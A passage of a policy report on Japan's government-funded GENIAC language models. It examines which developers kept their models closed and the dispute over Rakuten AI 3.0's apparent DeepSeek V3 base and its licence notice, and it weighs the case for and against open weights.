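### Models kept closed or sold as a service

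Kotoba Technologies became less open with each GENIAC cycle. In the first, it planned to release the weights of a small speech model to academic institutions, and to companies that accepted conditions. In the second, it offered only the supporting models for transcribing and labelling audio. In the third, it listed nothing for publication. Meanwhile, it moved from research towards commercial products, including an interpreting app.

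SyntheticGestalt planned to publish a small version of its second-cycle model and distribute the full version through the Google and Amazon cloud marketplaces. AI inside offered code, test data and know-how in that cycle, but no model. The anime AI company AiHUB intended to share some of its models only with selected recipients such as the National Institute of Informatics. The Japan Agency for Marine-Earth Science and Technology, a public research agency, was developing a paid model for writing corporate climate reports and said it might eventually publish a second model for local disaster planning.

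Fujitsu promised to release some results on Hugging Face and GitHub. At the end of the first cycle, it also told METI about its plans for Takane, a language model for secure business use. A developer can release a research model to attract attention and still earn revenue from a commercial product.

### Third-cycle promises by late 2026

Ricoh has at least partly kept its promise to publish models without customer data. In March 2026 it released Qwen3-VL-Ricoh-8B-20260227 free of charge, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *Ricoh Develops Multimodal Large Language Model with Reasoning Performance* (2026). The model reads complex documents with charts and tables. Ricoh also developed a 32-billion-parameter version, but the free release covers the smaller one. The lack of a charge does not settle whether a company may modify or redistribute the model.

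Rakuten also released the disputed model Rakuten AI 3.0. On its project sheet, it had promised open weights and details of the architecture and evaluation, but said it would keep the training data and training code private.

Releases by the other 13 developers that promised weights are unconfirmed, but this does not mean they broke their promises. Some may have published a model without mentioning GENIAC, and the drug discovery company Alivexis had always planned to publish its model with papers or conference talks after the project ended.

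The developers gave releases little attention when the cycle began. METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Awardees Present Initiatives Driving Real-World AI Adoption* (2025) quotes ten of them on their plans. They talked mainly about accuracy, cost and customers, and none mentioned releasing the weights of its new model, although six had promised to do so on their project sheets.

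## Should publicly funded Japanese models be open?

The argument over openness in Japan intensified in March 2026, when the online shopping and telecoms group Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 with open weights, as it had promised. Users who looked through the files found signs that the model was a further-trained version of DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Some accused Rakuten of removing DeepSeek's licence notice, while others objected to the government paying for a model with a Chinese base.

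### From project sheet to release

In July 2025, Rakuten (2025) announced that it had won a place in GENIAC's third cycle and would start work in August on a language model for personalised AI agents. According to NEDO's project sheet, the core of the model would be "Factorization Memory", a technique for processing long inputs efficiently. Rakuten wanted to overcome the limits of attention, the mechanism most language models use to relate each word to the others, so that the model could process a shopper's long history. The sheet does not mention a base model.

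Rakuten (2025) announced the model in December 2025, saying it had drawn on the best models from the open-source community and promising open weights the following spring. In its press release of 17 March 2026, Rakuten (2026) called the model "Japan's largest high-performance AI model" and acknowledged that GENIAC had paid part of the training cost. The model card (Rakuten, 2026) gives the size and licence.

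| | Project sheet, 2025 | Release, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core design | Factorization Memory | Mixture of experts (only some of the model's expert networks process each token) |
| Size | Not given | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active per token |
| Training data | 4 to 5 trillion tokens of selected open text | Rakuten's own bilingual data, amount not given |
| Weights | Open | Open, under Apache 2.0 |

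Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the model's configuration file contains the label "deepseek_v3". According to *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media, the number of layers (61) and their width (7,168) also match DeepSeek's.

These settings specify which architecture the software should build, but do not show where the weights came from. Rakuten is very unlikely to have trained DeepSeek's design from random weights, given what it said in December and its reported decision to acknowledge DeepSeek's copyright after the release. Both companies publish their weights, so anyone with enough storage could compare them. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the two sets would be close if Rakuten had started from DeepSeek's, and unrelated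 if it had started from random weights.

Rakuten does not mention Factorization Memory in its press release or on the model card. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a compressed copy of the model from the Hugging Face user rakuten-junliu, lists DeepSeek's form of attention among its components. The public therefore received an open model, but apparently not the one described on the project sheet. Rakuten may have had a good reason, since adapting a proven model is much less risky than scaling up a new design. It is unclear whether NEDO agreed to the change.

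Rakuten had also planned to match or beat the best existing open-source models. King of Computer Media points out that Rakuten compared Rakuten AI 3.0 with two much smaller models, GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B and ABEJA-QwQ32b, and with no open model of similar size. The most useful comparison would have been with DeepSeek V3 itself, because it would have shown how much the publicly funded training added. Both smaller models are also Japanese adaptations of foreign models, from OpenAI and Alibaba, but their developers kept the base model's name in the new model's name.

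### The missing licence notice

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek now uses for V3, allowed Rakuten to modify the model and release it commercially as long as it kept the copyright notice and licence text. King of Computer Media reported that Rakuten first published the model under Apache 2.0 without DeepSeek's licence file, then added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after users complained. Critics called this "license laundering", meaning putting a new licence on someone else's work to hide where it came from.

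The evidence for this sequence is weaker than the evidence for the configuration file, because it comes from one openly hostile article. If the account is right, Rakuten broke the main condition of a very generous licence, at least briefly. The omission could have been careless, although the article presents it as a deliberate attempt to erase DeepSeek's name.

Rakuten can easily correct the fault if it started from a version of V3 under the MIT licence. Apache 2.0 provides for a NOTICE file, and anyone who redistributes the model must pass on the attributions in it. Rakuten can license its own changes under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek's notice would still cover the rest.

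The correction would not be enough for the original V3 of December 2024. DeepSeek released that version's code under MIT but the model under its own licence, as a contributor noted in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum. The model licence, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include DeepSeek's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement and to notify later users. Apache 2.0 by itself contains no such restrictions.

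DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence when it released an improved V3 in March 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reported. Rakuten's GENIAC project began five months later, so Rakuten had little reason to use the older version. MIT is therefore the more likely licence, but Rakuten does not say which version it used in its press release or on the model card.

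King of Computer Media reported that Rakuten had not responded to the criticism, and METI and NEDO have made no known public reply. Officials may have known about Rakuten's use of DeepSeek, because METI can ask grant recipients which outside models they use. Reviewers also had to consider intellectual property in existing models, so it would be useful to know what Rakuten told them.

Some people object to the base model itself, and restoring the notice does not address their objection. The same article quotes a complaint that it was "emotionally unacceptable" for Rakuten to take government subsidies and then fine-tune a Chinese model. But METI's rules for the third cycle allowed developers to continue training an existing model from any country.

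A Japanese AI researcher known as umiyuki made a narrower criticism, asking why Rakuten had been open about building its earlier 7-billion-parameter model on Mistral-7B but was vague this time. *Rakuten's Open LLM Tops Performance Charts in Japanese*, a Rakuten Today article about the earlier model, does credit Mistral-7B by name. This criticism is more convincing, because Rakuten was free to choose DeepSeek but did not disclose the choice in its press release.

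### The case for open weights

On its project sheet, Rakuten said that publishing the weights would ensure the public character of the work, and that the company would speed up innovation by working with other developers and sharing its findings with academics through papers. Ting Cai, Rakuten's chief AI and data officer, said on the model's release that sharing open models would accelerate AI development in Japan. There is also an economic argument for openness, which is that training a model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing. Once taxpayers have helped to pay for the training, keeping other firms out deprives those firms of something useful and saves little money.

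One argument against openness is that taxpayers cover only part of the cost. As a large company, Rakuten had to pay at least half of the eligible costs itself, and a company that cannot earn anything from the result may not do so again. A start-up whose only product is a model has much more to lose from openness than Rakuten, which benefits from its model even if competitors have a copy. Rakuten said the model could cut the cost of AI in its own services by up to 90%.

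The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a family of models released under Apache 2.0, argues for openness on grounds of national autonomy and scientific understanding. On autonomy, it argues that a country that depends on a few outside developers may be unable to build AI that meets its own linguistic and social needs. A closed model from a Japanese company would also reduce that dependence, although its customers would then depend on that company.

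The scientific argument for openness is that outsiders cannot properly study how a model's abilities, biases and risks arise if the developer keeps the whole process internal. This argument is harder to answer, but open weights alone are not enough for such study, as the report itself argues, and Rakuten is keeping its training data and code private.

Even so, the dispute over Rakuten AI 3.0 shows that weights and configuration files alone can help outsiders check a developer's claims. Users found the link to DeepSeek in less than a day. If Rakuten had only sold access through an API, the public might never have learned of it. The risk of discovery also gives a developer that does not want to advertise its base model a reason to stay closed. METI could remove that incentive by naming the base model used in every project it funds.

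Cai also hoped that other developers would build on Rakuten's earlier model, as his team had built on Mistral's. Within GENIAC, Precision used the llm-jp models in this way for its medical work. But developers usually want the strongest free model, which is often Chinese. TrendForce reports that Nikkei rated 92 models on Japanese tasks and ranked DeepSeek first among open models and Alibaba second. Six of the ten best models from Japanese companies were built on DeepSeek or Qwen. Another open Japanese model is therefore useful to other developers mainly if it does something better than the foreign ones.

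A model can also be too large for most potential users. Hugging Face showed only 81 downloads of Rakuten AI 3.0 in one month. Because the weights are open, a user named rakuten-junliu, whose connection to Rakuten is unclear, could compress the model to about 368 gigabytes. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 85.3 to 84.7. But the tests of the compressed version still used eight data-centre GPUs, which few small companies have.

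For those with the hardware, running a model locally avoids two risks of relying on a foreign service. The first is losing control of data. King of Computer Media notes that Japan's privacy regulator warned that DeepSeek stores the personal data it obtains on servers in China, and that Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank banned employees from using DeepSeek. A company that runs Rakuten AI 3.0 on its own servers does not need to send anything to DeepSeek, although the article implies that the model has the same problem. The second risk is losing access. The think tank 大和総研 (2026) (Daiwa Institute of Research) cites a Nikkei report that China's Moonshot AI stopped accepting new users in July 2026 because it was short of computing power.

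Local use does not require a public release, though. Nishika, another third-cycle developer, plans to supply government offices and companies, under contract, with a small model that summarises meetings. It should run on an ordinary PC with 8 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. Running the model locally keeps the customer's data private, but outsiders cannot inspect the model or adapt it for other uses.

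### The case for keeping some models closed

Client data is the strongest reason to withhold weights. Taxpayers help pay for the computing, but that does not entitle anyone to see the factory programs that Airion's partners supply. This reason applies only to versions trained on such data, so it does not justify ABEJA or Ricoh withholding other versions.

Developers also need to recover their costs, but they can sometimes do so while publishing a model. According to NEDO's sheet for Alivexis, the drug discovery company intends to publish its model, license it to others and earn money from the compounds it finds. This works best when the developer has something else to sell, such as drug candidates or support. SyntheticGestalt also designs molecules, but it plans to sell the model itself, so free weights could undercut its main source of income.

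NEDO's leak safeguards reflect a concern that valuable Japanese technology could reach competitors. Open weights pose little risk of this when the base model is already public and the developer keeps its data and training methods private, as Rakuten does. Releasing a model with a new architecture is riskier. If Rakuten had released one built around Factorization Memory, competitors could have studied the design and used it in their own products. However, Rakuten had promised to publish the architecture anyway, so the objection would have applied to its whole plan for openness, not just to releasing the weights.

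The risk of misuse may matter more as open models improve. 大和総研 notes that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that China's Z.ai released in June 2026, attracted attention for its performance in cybersecurity. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is public, users can train it further to weaken its safeguards, and licence restrictions are unlikely to stop criminals.

Some people in the Japanese debate treat this as a problem with Chinese models in particular. But an expert who had drawn attention by saying that Chinese models carry out dangerous instructions later clarified, in an interview with the technology publication ITmedia, that a model's country of origin is not the essential question (村田, 2026). On that view, a Japanese developer should test its own model for misuse before releasing it, whatever base model it used.

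At present, a Japanese model that is weaker than the best freely available foreign models gives attackers little they do not already have. That would change if a Japanese developer trained a model that was unusually capable at hacking or biology. Because GENIAC funds models for uses ranging from meeting notes to drug design, a single rule for all its projects would be a poor way to manage misuse.

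### What counts as a domestic model?

People disagree about whether a "domestic" model must be trained from scratch or can be adapted from foreign weights. *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (The Japan News, September 2025) reported that the government planned to back a model based on Japanese data and technology, so that Japan would not have to rely on AI from the United States and China. A model built on DeepSeek or Llama fits this description poorly, even though it uses some Japanese data and technology. GENIAC has always been broader, since METI funds both approaches.

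Rakuten has used both as well. In February 2025, it described the 1.5-billion-parameter Rakuten AI 2.0 mini as "trained from scratch" (Rakuten, 2025). It did not say this about Rakuten AI 3.0, which has over 400 times as many parameters. Calling the newer model Japan's largest was not plainly false, since a Japanese company developed it further. But many readers would take the phrase to mean that Rakuten had built the whole model, and Rakuten did little to correct that impression.

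The importance of training a model from scratch, rather than adapting an existing one, depends on why Japan wants domestic models. If the main concern is data leaving the country, where the servers are matters more than where the weights came from. If the goal is to train engineers who can build a large model without outside help, adapting an existing one is a poor substitute for pretraining, although it still teaches useful skills. Training from scratch also gives a developer more control over what the model learns and how to license it, but it is expensive, and the result may still be worse than a free foreign model further trained on Japanese text.

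Depending on foreign weights is less risky than depending on a foreign service, because the supplier cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. It can still stop publishing new versions or change their terms. DeepSeek loosened its terms when it moved V3 to the MIT licence, but it could tighten them for a later model. A Japanese company would then have to stay with an ageing base model, find another supplier or pay for its own pretraining.

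American base models raise the same issue, although the complaints about Rakuten focused on China. In July 2026, Nvidia said that the Institute of Science Tokyo, SB Intuitions and Stockmark were adopting its Nemotron models to build "locally developed" AI, according to GamesBeat's *Japanese companies embrace Nvidia Nemotron open models*. Stockmark had used GENIAC money to train 100-billion-parameter models from scratch. If the aim is to avoid relying on either the United States or China, a model based on Nemotron is no more domestic than one based on DeepSeek.
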